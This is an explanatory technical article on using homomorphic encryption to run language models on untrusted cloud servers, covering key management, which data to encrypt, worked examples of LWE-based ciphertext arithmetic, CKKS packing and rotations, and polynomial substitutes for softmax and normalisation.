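# Homomorphic encryption for running AI models on untrusted clouds: practical limits and key management

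## The parties, the promise and what can be encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers it cannot read. The computer takes encrypted values (ciphertexts) and produces another ciphertext, which only someone with the secret key can decrypt into a readable value (a plaintext). Neural networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, so a computer can in principle run one on encrypted numbers from start to finish.

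Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to sell access to it, but owns no data centre, so it rents processors from a cloud provider. Its main asset is the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produced. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the company cannot take the copy back. The company wants the rented machines to run the model without the cloud provider being able to read the data they process.

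With ordinary encryption, the company can encrypt the weights before uploading them and keep them encrypted on the provider's disks, which protects them from wiretaps and stolen drives. But inference, the running of a trained model on an input, involves matrix multiplications that need direct access to the weights' actual values, as *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, points out. The decryption key therefore has to reach the rented machine, where the weights sit in memory in readable form and whoever controls the machine can copy them. The customer's data is exposed in the same way, because a server must normally decrypt it before processing, as *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) notes.

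The guide's remedy is the enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to be unreadable to the operator. It mentions homomorphic encryption only in a footnote, as not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. With homomorphic encryption, the weights would never have to be readable on the rented machine, so their owner would rely on the mathematics of the encryption rather than on a chip maker.

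### Three parties and three kinds of key

Such a computation involves three parties. The model owner has the weights. The user supplies the input, such as a medical image or a question, and wants the answer. The cloud runs the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what each party wants to protect from the other two: the owner wants to hide the weights, and the user wants to hide the input and output. The cloud wants to be able to assure both that it doesn't see the weights, the input or the output.

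Many papers assume that the model owner runs its own machines, so they have only two parties, a "client" and a "server". This changes the problem considerably, because the weights no longer need to be hidden from the server.

There are also three kinds of keys. The public key encrypts data and can be given to anyone, while the secret key decrypts it. The cloud needs evaluation keys for some operations on ciphertexts, above all multiplying two of them. Evaluation keys cannot decrypt anything. In *EI-DDLGN* (2026), a recent system for encrypted inference, the server holds them and still cannot recover the inputs or the outputs.

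*Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, by Craig Gentry, who built the first fully homomorphic scheme, compares homomorphic encryption to a jeweller's locked glovebox. The jeweller does not trust her workers with gold and diamonds, so she locks the materials in a transparent box with gloves built into its wall. The workers can assemble a ring inside the box but cannot take anything out. The padlock, which anyone can snap shut, represents the public key, the key that opens it represents the secret key, and the gloves represent the homomorphic property.

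Gentry also points out that the analogy is imperfect, because the jeweller's workers can see what is in the box, whereas a cloud operator working on ciphertexts sees nothing useful. Encryption adds fresh randomness each time, so two ciphertexts of the same number look unrelated, and the operator cannot tell whether a newly computed ciphertext holds the same value as one stored earlier. The operator therefore could not tell which of a model owner's encrypted weights are zero.

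Most of this work assumes a *semi-honest* cloud, also called honest-but-curious. *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025), which presents a software framework for encrypted image classifiers, uses the standard definition, in which each party follows the protocol but tries to infer what it can about the other's private data from everything it handles. This covers an administrator who dumps the memory and keeps every ciphertext to study later, but not a cloud that tampers with messages or refuses service. *FHEON* also excludes side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use.

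The assumption that the cloud operator is curious but follows the protocol already allows for copying, so it addresses the main fear of an owner worried about a copied file. The assumption is more worrying if the operator can send doctored ciphertexts to whoever holds the secret key and observe the reaction. Encryption by itself also doesn't prove that the cloud ran the right model.

### Encrypting the input, the weights or both

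A neural network multiplies weights by values derived from the input, and either or both can be encrypted, which gives three arrangements. Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues (2018) supported all three in *nGraph-HE*, Intel's compiler software for encrypted neural networks, and timed them on a two-processor server using the same small network for recognising handwritten digits.

| What is encrypted | What the cloud can read | Who normally holds the secret key | Time for one run |
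|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | The weights | The user | 16.7 s |
| Weights only | The input | The model owner | 53.3 s |
| Input and weights | Neither | Depends on who trusts whom | 59.5 s |

The output is a ciphertext in every row. The times are for one run on a batch of images, and a run took about as long for one image as for 4,096.

Some current systems encrypt the client's input but leave the model's weights readable to the server. In *Fiona* (2026), for example, the client sends encrypted input, the server multiplies the ciphertexts by weights it holds in plaintext, and the client decrypts the prediction. This hides the user's data from the server. The weights are also hidden from the user, mainly because they never leave the server. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) states that only the server knows the weights, which it stores in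 plaintext, and uses "model confidentiality" to mean confidentiality towards the client.

This arrangement does not protect the weights from whoever operates the server. *EI-DDLGN* treats that protection as out of scope and assumes the server knows the architecture and everything the network has learned. For the company in the opening example, such a system would protect customers' questions from the cloud provider but leave the company's weights as exposed as before.

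**Unencrypted input, encrypted weights.** Boemer and colleagues considered a company that deploys a proprietary model to untrusted servers. In *PrivDNN*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a version in which the untrusted machine belongs to the user. The model owner encrypts a small set of neurons that the network needs to perform well, then sends the partly encrypted model to the user, who runs it on unencrypted data. Only the owner can decrypt the output of the encrypted neurons, so the user multiplies it by a random number, sends it to the owner for decryption, divides the result by the same number and finishes the computation without encryption.

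Here the encrypted weights stay hidden from the user. The input stays hidden from the owner because it never leaves the user's machine, and the random factor masks the intermediate values that do. If a rented cloud ran the same model, the cloud would see the input, so the arrangement suits inputs that are not secret or users who run the model on their own machines.

For Boemer and colleagues, encrypting only the weights takes nearly as much time as encrypting everything. Multiplying a readable input by an encrypted weight gives a ciphertext, so every layer after the first multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts, just as it would if the input had been secret too. With readable weights, every multiplication by a weight in the network has a plaintext on one side.

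**The model's weights and the user's input can both be encrypted.** *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022) describes the case closest to the company's. A service provider wants to outsource predictions from its proprietary model to a cloud or an edge device. The provider and the user generate the keys together, encrypt the weights and the input under the public key, and send both to the server with the evaluation keys. The server returns an encrypted result. The number and type of layers remain public because hiding them would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

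*Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already proposed encrypting a trained network's weights homomorphically, distributing the encrypted network across untrusted machines and feeding it encrypted data. *HE-MAN* (2023), a tool for encrypted inference, normally leaves the model with its owner, but it also describes the option of encrypting the model and having a cloud run it, which is slower.

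If both the weights and the input are encrypted, a semi-honest cloud can read neither. What the owner and the user can learn about each other depends on who holds the secret key. If the user holds it and the weights are encrypted under the matching public key, the user could decrypt the model after obtaining the cloud's files.

The large majority of research encrypts the inputs and leaves the weights readable. Rizomiliotis and colleagues found that earlier work assumed either that the model owner also runs the infrastructure or that the model is public. Both assumptions let designers use the weights in plaintext. They call this a reasonable choice because, by their rough estimate, multiplying two ciphertexts takes ten times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext. Njungle and colleagues also put readable weights on their server, "as is typical", and say their framework could be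 extended to encrypted weights, though they did not pursue this.

The introductory diagram in *FHEON* shows a user querying an encrypted model in the cloud, but the system the paper describes and measures keeps the weights in plaintext, so a reader can easily confuse the two cases. Papers that report fast "encrypted inference" nearly always measure how fast a server processes an encrypted query using a model it can read.

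### From a loan company to CryptoNets

The problem is older than cloud computing. In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978) imagined a small loan company that kept its records on a commercial time-sharing computer, which many customers rented by the hour. The service's systems programmers could read anything stored there, so the company encrypted its records. It could then store and retrieve them, but could not have the computer calculate the average size of its outstanding loans.

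The paper lists four options for the company. It could buy its own computer, or use the service only for storage and do the arithmetic at the office. It could also persuade the service to modify its hardware so that data were decrypted only briefly, inside the processor, or use a special encryption function, a "privacy homomorphism", that let the service's computer work on the data without decrypting them. A model owner today has much the same options, and the third is essentially an enclave.

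Rivest and colleagues gave a few sample schemes to make the idea plausible and said that some were weak. In the discussion printed with the paper, Rivest conceded that all of them were vulnerable to an attacker who already knew part of the data. Brickell and Yacobi, in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, later broke four of the additive schemes, two of them from the ciphertexts alone.

The 1978 paper also identified a limit that would apply even to better schemes. If the computer can encrypt numbers it chooses and see which of two encrypted values is larger, it can find any stored value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. A secure scheme must therefore keep the result of any comparison encrypted.

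For three decades, the available schemes could either add or multiply encrypted values, but not both. *Can Homomorphic Encryption be Practical?* (Lauter, Naehrig and Vaikuntanathan, 2011) lists the systems of Goldwasser and Micali, ElGamal and Paillier as examples. Paillier's 1999 scheme supports addition, which is enough to total a column of encrypted loans. It can also compute a weighted sum if the weights are unencrypted, since multiplying by a known whole number is repeated addition, but not if both the weights and the inputs are encrypted. A 2005 scheme by Boneh, Goh and Nissim was a partial exception, allowing any number of additions and a single multiplication.

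In 2009 Gentry removed the limit with "fully" homomorphic encryption, which allows any number of additions and multiplications, and hence any computation. The definition also requires that decrypting the result take no more work than decrypting a fresh ciphertext, however long the computation was. Otherwise a cloud could satisfy it by returning the ciphertexts unchanged with a description of the computation, leaving the user to run it. Gentry also observed that the user could encrypt a description of the function itself, so the idea of hiding the program along with the data goes back to the first fully homomorphic scheme.

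The early schemes were far too slow to use. Two years later Lauter and colleagues argued for using "somewhat" homomorphic schemes, which allow only a fixed number of multiplications but run much faster. One use they proposed is an early example of encrypting a model's parameters. An investment firm uploads a costly proprietary model for predicting share prices to a cloud in encrypted form, and the cloud applies it to encrypted market data. The firm both owns the model and receives the answers, so it is the obvious holder of the only secret key.

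In *Crypto-Nets*, Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) credit Orlandi and colleagues with a 2007 neural network design that sent data back to the user at every non-linear step to be decrypted, processed and encrypted again. *Crypto-Nets* was mainly theoretical. It proved that a neural network can be approximated as closely as desired using only additions and multiplications, and that a cloud could therefore evaluate it on encrypted data without the user's help during the computation.

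The working system followed in 2016, when *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) ran a small network on encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, at about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. That rate depends on processing many images together. Ren and colleagues give 250 seconds for one evaluation, which implies a batch of roughly 4,100 images, and a user with a single image would have waited the full 250 seconds. Later work used *CryptoNets* as the standard point of comparison and adopted its division of roles, in which the user encrypts the data and keeps the secret key, and the cloud service holds the network unencrypted.

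## How an encrypted weight can be added and multiplied

Today's homomorphic schemes hide a number by adding a large random-looking mask, which the key holder can subtract, and a small random error, which the key holder rounds away. After the cloud computes on these masked numbers, the key holder can still work out the mask on the result.

### Encrypting a single weight

Suppose the model owner wants to encrypt a whole number m, such as a rounded weight. All the arithmetic is modulo some number q, so that results wrap around at q like hours on a clock. The owner picks a secret key s once. For each encryption the owner also draws a fresh random number a and a small random error e. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b), where

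b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q).

The product a·s is the mask. The scaling factor Δ (delta) is a fixed public number that multiplies the message to keep it separate from the error. To decrypt, the owner computes b − a·s, which leaves Δm + e, then divides by Δ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Cryptographers call the pair (a, b) a *learning with errors* ciphertext, after the problem of finding s from many such pairs. Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, derives the main schemes from this formula. Some works flip the sign of the mask and decrypt with b + a·s, but the method is otherwise the same.

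With q = 1000, s = 7 and Δ = 50, messages can range from 0 to 19. To encrypt the weight 4, the owner draws a = 123 and e = 2, then computes b = a·s + Δm + e = 861 + 200 + 2 = 1063, which is 63 modulo 1000. The cloud stores (123, 63). To decrypt, the owner computes 63 − 861 = −798, which is 202 modulo 1000, and rounds 202/50 = 4.04 to 4.

A second weight, 2, with a = 456 and e = −1, encrypts to (456, 291). The cloud adds the two ciphertexts part by part and gets (579, 354). The owner computes 354 − 579·7 = −3699, or 301 modulo 1000, and 301/50 rounds to 6, the sum of the weights. The error in the result is 2 − 1 = 1.

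To multiply the first weight by a readable input of 3, the cloud multiplies both parts of (123, 63) by 3 and gets (369, 189). This decrypts to 606, and 606/50 = 12.12, which rounds to 12. The error has grown from 2 to 6.

Here the weights are encrypted and the input is readable. The arithmetic is the same if the input is encrypted and the cloud holds a readable weight of 3. A neuron's weighted sum needs only addition and multiplication, so the cloud can compute it without an evaluation key if either the weights or the input is readable.

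In a real system, a and s are lists of numbers, because an attacker could try all thousand values of a single-number s. The product a·s is then the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues report in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* that an earlier community standard covered lists of 1,024 to 32,768 entries and that some systems now use longer ones. The entries of s are often just −1, 0 or 1, and the errors commonly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3.2.

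The small errors prevent any known method from recovering a well-chosen key in a feasible time. Without them, every ciphertext of a known message would be an exact linear equation in the entries of s, and an attacker with enough equations could solve for the key using basic algebra.

The public key is the pair (a, a·s + e), which is an encryption of zero. A user encrypts a message m by multiplying both parts of the pair by a fresh small random factor, adding new errors to both, and adding Δm to the second. This doesn't require the secret key s, and the result decrypts in the usual way with a slightly larger error.

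### How the error grows

Rounding recovers the message only while the error is smaller than Δ/2, which is 25 in the example. The ciphertext (200, 452) encrypts 1 with an error of 2. If the cloud multiplies it by 12, the owner gets 624, and 624/50 = 12.48 still rounds to 12. Multiplying by 13 instead raises the error to 26, so the owner gets 676, and 676/50 = 13.52 rounds to 14 rather than 13. Neither party would notice the mistake, because 14 is a plausible answer.

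Adding two ciphertexts adds their errors. Since the errors are positive as often as negative, they partly cancel, and the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of terms. Multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number multiplies the error by that number. Adding an unencrypted number doesn't increase the error, because the cloud adds Δ times that number to b.

### Multiplying two ciphertexts

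If both the weight and the input are encrypted, the cloud has to multiply one ciphertext by another. Each satisfies b − a·s = Δm + e, so multiplying the left-hand sides gives

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²,

and multiplying the right-hand sides gives

Δ²m₁m₂ + Δ(m₁e₂ + m₂e₁) + e₁e₂.

The cloud can compute b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ without knowing s. These three numbers encrypt the product m₁m₂, but decrypting them requires s² as well as s, and the scaling factor is now Δ².

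In the example, Δ² is 2,500, which is too large for the modulus of 1000. If q is raised to 1,000,000 and everything else stays the same, the two weights become (123, 1063) and (456, 3291). Modulo q, the cloud's three numbers are 498,333, 889,521 and 56,088. The owner computes 498,333 − 7·889,521 + 49·56,088, which is 19,998 modulo 1,000,000. Dividing by 2,500 and rounding gives 8, the product of 4 and 2.

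The error here is only −2 because the two middle terms happen to cancel. Had the second weight's error been +1 instead of −1, the owner would have got 20,402, an error of 402. That is still safely below half of 2,500, but multiplying ciphertexts uses up the room for error quickly because each error is multiplied by the other message and by Δ.

The cloud could keep computing on three-part ciphertexts, but multiplying two of them gives five parts, and the size and computation keep growing. *Relinearisation* brings a product back to two parts by removing the s² term. Falcetta and Roveri generally recommend doing this after every ciphertext-ciphertext multiplication in *Privacy-preserving deep learning with homomorphic encryption*.

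To make it possible, the key holder gives the cloud an encryption of s² under s, as one of the evaluation keys. In principle, the cloud multiplies this encryption by a₁a₂, which it can read, and adds the result to the other two parts. But this would also multiply the error inside the key by a₁a₂ = 56,088. Even an error of 1 would become 56,088, and any error above 1,250 ruins the message.

One remedy is for the owner to supply encryptions of 49, 490, 4,900 and so on, one for each decimal place, and for the cloud to multiply each by the matching digit of 56,088. The digits add up to 27, so if no key error is larger than 1, the total added error is at most 27. Another is to encrypt P·s², where P is a large number, with a modulus P times larger. The cloud multiplies by a₁a₂ and then divides by P, which shrinks the error along with everything else.

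*TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) uses both remedies and describes them as forms of *key switching*, which turns a ciphertext under one secret into a ciphertext of the same message under another.

Key switching accounts for most of the extra time. *FEnc²* (2026), a study of data layouts for encrypted image networks, reports about 4.8 milliseconds for multiplying two ciphertexts and 0.15 milliseconds for multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext. The first operation therefore takes 32 times as long as the second, whereas Rizomiliotis and colleagues had roughly estimated ten times.

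The difference in noise is just as large. Falcetta and Roveri measured the *noise budget*, roughly the number of bits by which the error can still grow before decryption fails. They used BFV, an exact scheme, at two values of N, the number of coefficients in each part of a ciphertext.

| State of the ciphertext | Budget left, N = 2,048 | Budget left, N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly encrypted | 30 | 81 |
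| After adding another ciphertext | 29 | 80 |
| After multiplying by a plaintext | 29 | 81 |
| After multiplying by another ciphertext | 5 | 52 |

At the smaller size, the cloud could multiply encrypted inputs by one layer of encrypted weights, but a second layer would exhaust the noise budget. With unencrypted weights it could compute many more layers, although large plaintext multipliers would use more of the budget than the small amount used here.

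### Thousands of values in one ciphertext

Encrypting weights one by one would be very wasteful. With a key of 1,024 entries, each hidden number needs a list of 1,024 random numbers plus b. Practical schemes therefore replace the numbers in the formula with polynomials:

b(X) = a(X)·s(X) + Δm(X) + e(X).

Each polynomial has N coefficients, where N is a power of two, and the rule X^N = −1 reduces powers of X at or above N to lower ones. For example, with N = 4, (1 + 2X)(3 + X³) = 3 + 6X + X³ + 2X⁴, which equals 1 + 6X + X³ because X⁴ = −1. One random polynomial now masks N coefficients at once, so a ciphertext takes about two numbers per hidden coefficient instead of a thousand. Addition, multiplication and relinearisation work as before.

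However, multiplying polynomials mixes their coefficients, while a neural network needs to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry. CKKS, the approximate scheme that most encrypted language models use, solves this by storing data as the polynomial's values at certain points instead of as its coefficients. If two polynomials have the values 3 and 5 at some point, their product has the value 15 there.

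The points are the N complex numbers that satisfy X^N = −1. They come in mirror-image pairs, and for a polynomial with real coefficients, the value at one point in a pair determines the value at the other. Only N/2 values can be chosen freely, so one CKKS ciphertext has N/2 slots. With N = 65,536, it holds 32,768 numbers, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all of them.

Ko works through an example with N = 4, two slots and a scaling factor of 1,024. The values 1.1 + 4.3i and 3.5 − 1.4i are encoded as the polynomial 2355 + 1195X + 1485X² + 2933X³, whose coefficients are rounded to whole numbers. Decoding gives 1.0997 + 4.3007i and 3.500 − 1.4003i, so rounding alone introduces a small error. For a neural network, the slots would normally hold real numbers.

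A weighted sum has to combine values from different slots, which slot-by-slot arithmetic can't do. The cloud therefore uses *rotation*, which shifts every value by a chosen number of slots, and values that pass the end wrap around. In Ko's example, substituting X⁵ for X turns the polynomial into 2355 − 1195X + 1485X² − 2933X³, which decodes to the same two values in swapped order.

The cloud can make this substitution in both parts of a ciphertext without decrypting anything. The result is encrypted under s(X⁵) instead of s(X), so the cloud then switches it back with an evaluation key made for that purpose. *ARK* (2022), a design for an encryption chip, points out that each rotation distance needs its own key. The cloud can use fewer keys by combining rotations, but it then has to perform more rotations. A rotation takes about as long as multiplying two ciphertexts, because both involve key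 switching.

Suppose four slots hold (1, 2, 3, 4). The cloud rotates them by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds this to the original, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates that sum by one place and adds the two again, after which every slot holds the total, 10. Each step doubles the number of values in each sum, so adding up 32,768 slots takes only 15 rotations.

### A matrix times a vector

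Suppose a neural network layer has this matrix of weights and receives the input vector (1, 2, 3, 4):

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The answer should be (16, 11, 15, 16). The cloud could multiply each row by the input and add across the slots, but that takes two rotations per row and leaves the four results in separate ciphertexts. The *diagonal method* stores the matrix by its diagonals instead, continuing at the left edge whenever a diagonal runs off the right. The cloud multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the input:

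| Diagonal of weights | Input rotated by | Rotated input | Slot-by-slot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (2, 0, 3, 8) |
| (1, 2, 1, 3) | 1 | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (2, 6, 4, 3) |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (0, 4, 0, 2) |
| (3, 1, 4, 1) | 3 | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (12, 1, 8, 3) |

Adding the last column slot by slot gives (16, 11, 15, 16) in a single ciphertext. The cloud has done three rotations, four multiplications and three additions.

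The procedure is the same whether or not the weights are encrypted. If the weights are secret, the model owner encrypts the four diagonals before uploading them, and the four multiplications are between ciphertexts. At the speeds in *FEnc²*, the whole product would take about 15 milliseconds with readable weights and 34 with encrypted ones. The gap is far smaller than 32-fold because the rotations take the same time in both cases.

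That comparison changes as matrices grow. Köstler and Guimarães describe a standard refinement that needs only about √n rotations for n diagonals, though still n multiplications. This helps most when the weights are readable, because rotations then make up most of the computation. With encrypted weights, the cloud can save time by adding the three-part products and then relinearising only the total. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists this among the usual optimisations.

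The tutorial also shows why a language model cannot entirely avoid multiplying ciphertexts by each other. The model's attention step multiplies values derived from the input by other values derived from the input. If the user's text is encrypted, both are ciphertexts, even when the cloud can read every weight.

For multiplying two matrices, the tutorial describes arranging all of a matrix's entries in one list by moving diagonally and wrapping around at the edges. A matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8) and (9, 10, 11, 12) becomes 1, 6, 11, 4, 5, 10, 3, 8, 9, 2, 7, 12. The cloud can then compute a matrix product by adding slot-by-slot products of rotated ciphertexts.

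Some systems fill the slots with inputs from several queries instead, which needs fewer rotations. Lim and colleagues object that this relies on strong assumptions, because either one user has to submit many queries at once or several users have to share a key.

### Rescaling and levels

Each multiplication squares the scaling factor, so the first raises it from Δ to Δ². If the cloud kept squaring the result, the factor would grow to Δ⁴, then Δ⁸, and ten multiplications would need a modulus larger than Δ¹⁰²⁴. CKKS avoids this by *rescaling*. After each multiplication, the cloud divides both parts of the ciphertext by Δ and rounds.

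In the earlier example, the product of 4 and 2 decrypted to about 20,000, or 8 times 2,500, with a modulus of 1,000,000. Dividing by 50 turns this into about 400, or 8 times 50, which restores the original scaling factor of 50. The rounding adds an error of at most 4. A larger s would increase this error, which is one reason for using keys whose entries are only −1, 0 and 1.

The modulus also shrinks, from 1,000,000 to 20,000. A second multiplication and rescaling would reduce it to 400, which is too small to hold another product at scale 2,500. The ciphertext therefore started with two levels. *TETRIS* (2024), a system for exploring encrypted datasets, gives the general rule that multiplication must stop once the remaining modulus is between Δ and Δ².

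In practice, q is the product of a chain of prime numbers, most of them close to Δ. The cloud stores each coefficient as its remainders after division by these primes, because the coefficients are far too long for a processor to handle directly. Each rescaling removes one prime from the chain, so the number of levels left is the number of primes the cloud can still remove.

Additions and rotations use no levels, so the number of levels a computation needs depends on its longest chain of multiplications, not on the total number of multiplications. The cloud can multiply eight encrypted numbers in three levels by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one remains. Multiplying them one after another would take seven levels.

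In CKKS, multiplying by a readable weight also uses a level. Weights are usually fractions, so the cloud has to multiply them by Δ and round the results before using them, and the product with the ciphertext then needs rescaling. The matrix product above therefore takes one level whether or not the weights are encrypted, though encrypting them makes each multiplication slower.

*Orion* (2023), a framework that converts ordinary neural networks to encrypted ones, explains that two ciphertexts must also be at the same level before the cloud can multiply them. An input that has passed through ten layers has fewer levels left than a freshly encrypted weight, so the cloud discards primes from the weight's ciphertext until the levels match. This leaves the message and its scaling factor unchanged.

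Adding levels weakens security unless the polynomials are also made longer, which increases computation. Each level multiplies q by another prime, while the error in a fresh ciphertext stays the same size. The error therefore becomes smaller relative to q, which makes s easier to find. For any given N, there is a largest modulus that meets the usual security standard, and this limit also applies to the enlarged modulus of the key-switching keys.

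The permitted length of q in digits grows roughly in proportion to N. Doubling the number of levels therefore roughly doubles both N and the length of each coefficient. The ciphertext then takes about four times the memory but has only twice as many slots, and every operation on it is slower. A designer can instead keep N fixed and use bootstrapping to refresh ciphertexts that have run out of levels, but in CKKS, bootstrapping itself typically uses 13 to 15 levels, according to *Orion*.

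### The main families of schemes

BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE all build on the same formula, but they differ in what they store and in what they do with the error. Bossuat and colleagues expected the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to standardise all four (TFHE under the name CGGI), as well as DM, a relative of TFHE.

| | BFV and BGV | CKKS | TFHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of value | Whole numbers | Real or complex numbers | Bits or short whole numbers |
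| Values per ciphertext | Up to N | Up to N/2 | Usually one |
| Result | Exact, modulo a fixed number t | Approximate | Exact, with a small chance of failure |
| Particular strength | Exact counts and database queries | Large matrix products | Any function of a small value, by table look-up |

The single-number example follows BFV, which rounds the error away completely. Results are exact only within a fixed range of size t, and results outside it wrap around. In the example t is 20, so if the cloud multiplies the encrypted weight 4 by 5, the owner decrypts 0 instead of 20, even though the error is well within bounds. *Zeppelin* (2026), an implementation of BFV for microcontrollers, contrasts this wrap-around with the gradual loss of precision in CKKS.

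BGV instead puts the message at the low end of the number. The key holder subtracts the mask to get m + t·e, then removes the error by taking the remainder after division by t. With t = 20, a message of 4 and an error of 2 give 44, whose remainder is 4.

Ko's summary table lists BFV as allowing unlimited multiplications even without bootstrapping. This can only mean that BFV has no fixed chain of levels to use up, because the budgets Falcetta and Roveri measured show that the error still eventually ends the computation.

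CKKS treats the error as part of the number. With a scaling factor Δ of 50, it would decrypt 202 as 4.04 instead of rounding the result to 4. A larger Δ reduces the error but uses up more of the modulus at each level. Neural networks already work with rounded numbers, so they can usually tolerate these small errors. Accepting them lets CKKS handle fractional weights directly and process thousands at a time.

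In TFHE, the cloud can apply a look-up table to the hidden value while it refreshes a ciphertext, as *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) explains. A table can represent any function of a small number, including comparisons, which the other schemes have to build out of additions and multiplications. The tradeoff for this flexibility is that TFHE lacks packing and handles values one at a time, which is a serious handicap for a large matrix of weights.

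TFHE and CKKS both need between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much memory and computation as unencrypted computing, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used an AI coding system to speed up both schemes on Google's machine-learning chips.

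## Which operations are missing and how they are replaced

CKKS provides only addition, multiplication and rotation. A language model also has to divide, take square roots and pick the largest of many numbers, so designers must build these steps from those three operations or work around them.

### One layer, step by step

Current language models are mostly *transformers*, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers. In existing encrypted systems the user's own machine does this before encrypting anything, as Lim and colleagues note. Each layer then goes through these steps:

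| Step | What the cloud computes | Available? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides each token's values by their typical size | Squares and sums are; 1/√x is missing |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies the result by three weight matrices | Yes |
| Attention scores | Multiplies queries by keys to compare tokens | Yes |
| Softmax | Turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 | Sums are; eˣ and 1/x are missing |
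| Mixing | Adds up the values in proportion to the shares | Yes |
| Output | Multiplies by a weight matrix and adds the layer's input | Yes |
| Second normalisation | As above | 1/√x is missing |
| Feed-forward network | Multiplies by large weight matrices, with a curved function (GELU or SiLU) in between | Matrix products are; GELU and SiLU are missing |

SiLU, for example, is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token. The simplest method is to pick the token with the highest score, but CKKS cannot find a maximum directly either.

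The missing functions act on intermediate values, which are encrypted whether the owner encrypts the weights or the user encrypts the input, so the same substitutes work in both cases. However, nearly all the groups that measured these substitutes encrypted the input and left the weights unencrypted.

Only a small part of each step is missing from CKKS. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) breaks one common form of normalisation into seven operations, six of which CKKS handles well. Yet in CacheMir, the earlier system ROSETTA builds on, the steps containing missing functions took more than 70% of the running time when a model generated text one token at a time.

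### Approximating a function with a polynomial

A polynomial such as 2 − 3x + x² needs only additions and multiplications, so the cloud can evaluate it on a ciphertext. The designer chooses an interval of inputs and a maximum error, then looks for a polynomial that stays within that error of the function it replaces throughout the interval. A wider interval or a smaller error requires a higher *degree*, the highest power of x. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so a polynomial of degree 64 uses at least six levels.

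Softmax contains two missing functions, the exponential and division. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If a token's three scores are 0, −1 and −3 after subtracting the largest, the exact answer is 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Lim and colleagues approximate the exponential eˣ as (1 + x/128)¹²⁸. The cloud divides each score by 128, adds 1 and squares the result seven times. For scores of 0, −1 and −3, this gives 1, 0.366 and 0.048, which sum to 1.414. The exact values are 1, 0.368 and 0.050.

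The cloud now has to compute 1/1.414, which it can do by Newton's method. If x is an estimate of 1/a, then x(2 − ax) is a better one. Starting from 1, the estimates are 0.586, 0.686 and 0.706, and the exact value is 0.707. Multiplying the last estimate by the three exponentials gives 0.706, 0.259 and 0.034, each within about 0.001 of the correct value.

The seven squarings use seven levels. The first Newton step is only a subtraction, so it uses none. The other two steps use two levels each, and the final multiplication uses one more. One softmax therefore uses twelve levels, assuming the division by 128 has been folded into the weights.

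Outside the intended interval, the approximation can be far off. The exponential of −300 is practically zero, but 1 − 300/128 is about −1.34, and squaring that seven times gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁶. Newton's method has a similar limit. When started from 1, it works only for totals between 0 and 2. For a total of 2.5, the estimates of its reciprocal are −0.5, −1.6 and −9.9, and they keep getting worse. The cloud could not detect the error, because the resulting ciphertext looks like any other.

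Dividing all totals by a large constant keeps them below 2 but makes some of them tiny. A total of 0.01 needs ten Newton steps to get within 0.1% of its reciprocal, which would use 18 levels. Designers therefore try to keep the range of possible inputs narrow.

One way to compute softmax on encrypted data is to first divide the scores by a power of two, so that the exponential only has to be accurate on a short interval. Squaring the resulting shares and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the softmax of scores twice as large, and the cloud repeats this until it has undone the division. Themis, an open-source system by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), runs Llama 3 8B, Meta's openly released model with 8 billion parameters, on encrypted prompts. It uses two such rounds in most of the model's 32 layers and five in the last.

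They set the interval for each function by running the model on sample text, recording the function's most extreme inputs and widening the range by a factor of 1.2. Typical extremes were similar on two collections of text, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the inputs will stay within the interval for every prompt.

A few unusually large values can make a wide interval necessary for all the others. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) reduces these outliers without retraining. It puts a fixed public prefix before the prompt to absorb the extreme values that tend to arise at the start of a text. It also spreads large values across many coordinates with a rotation that the owner merges into the weights beforehand.

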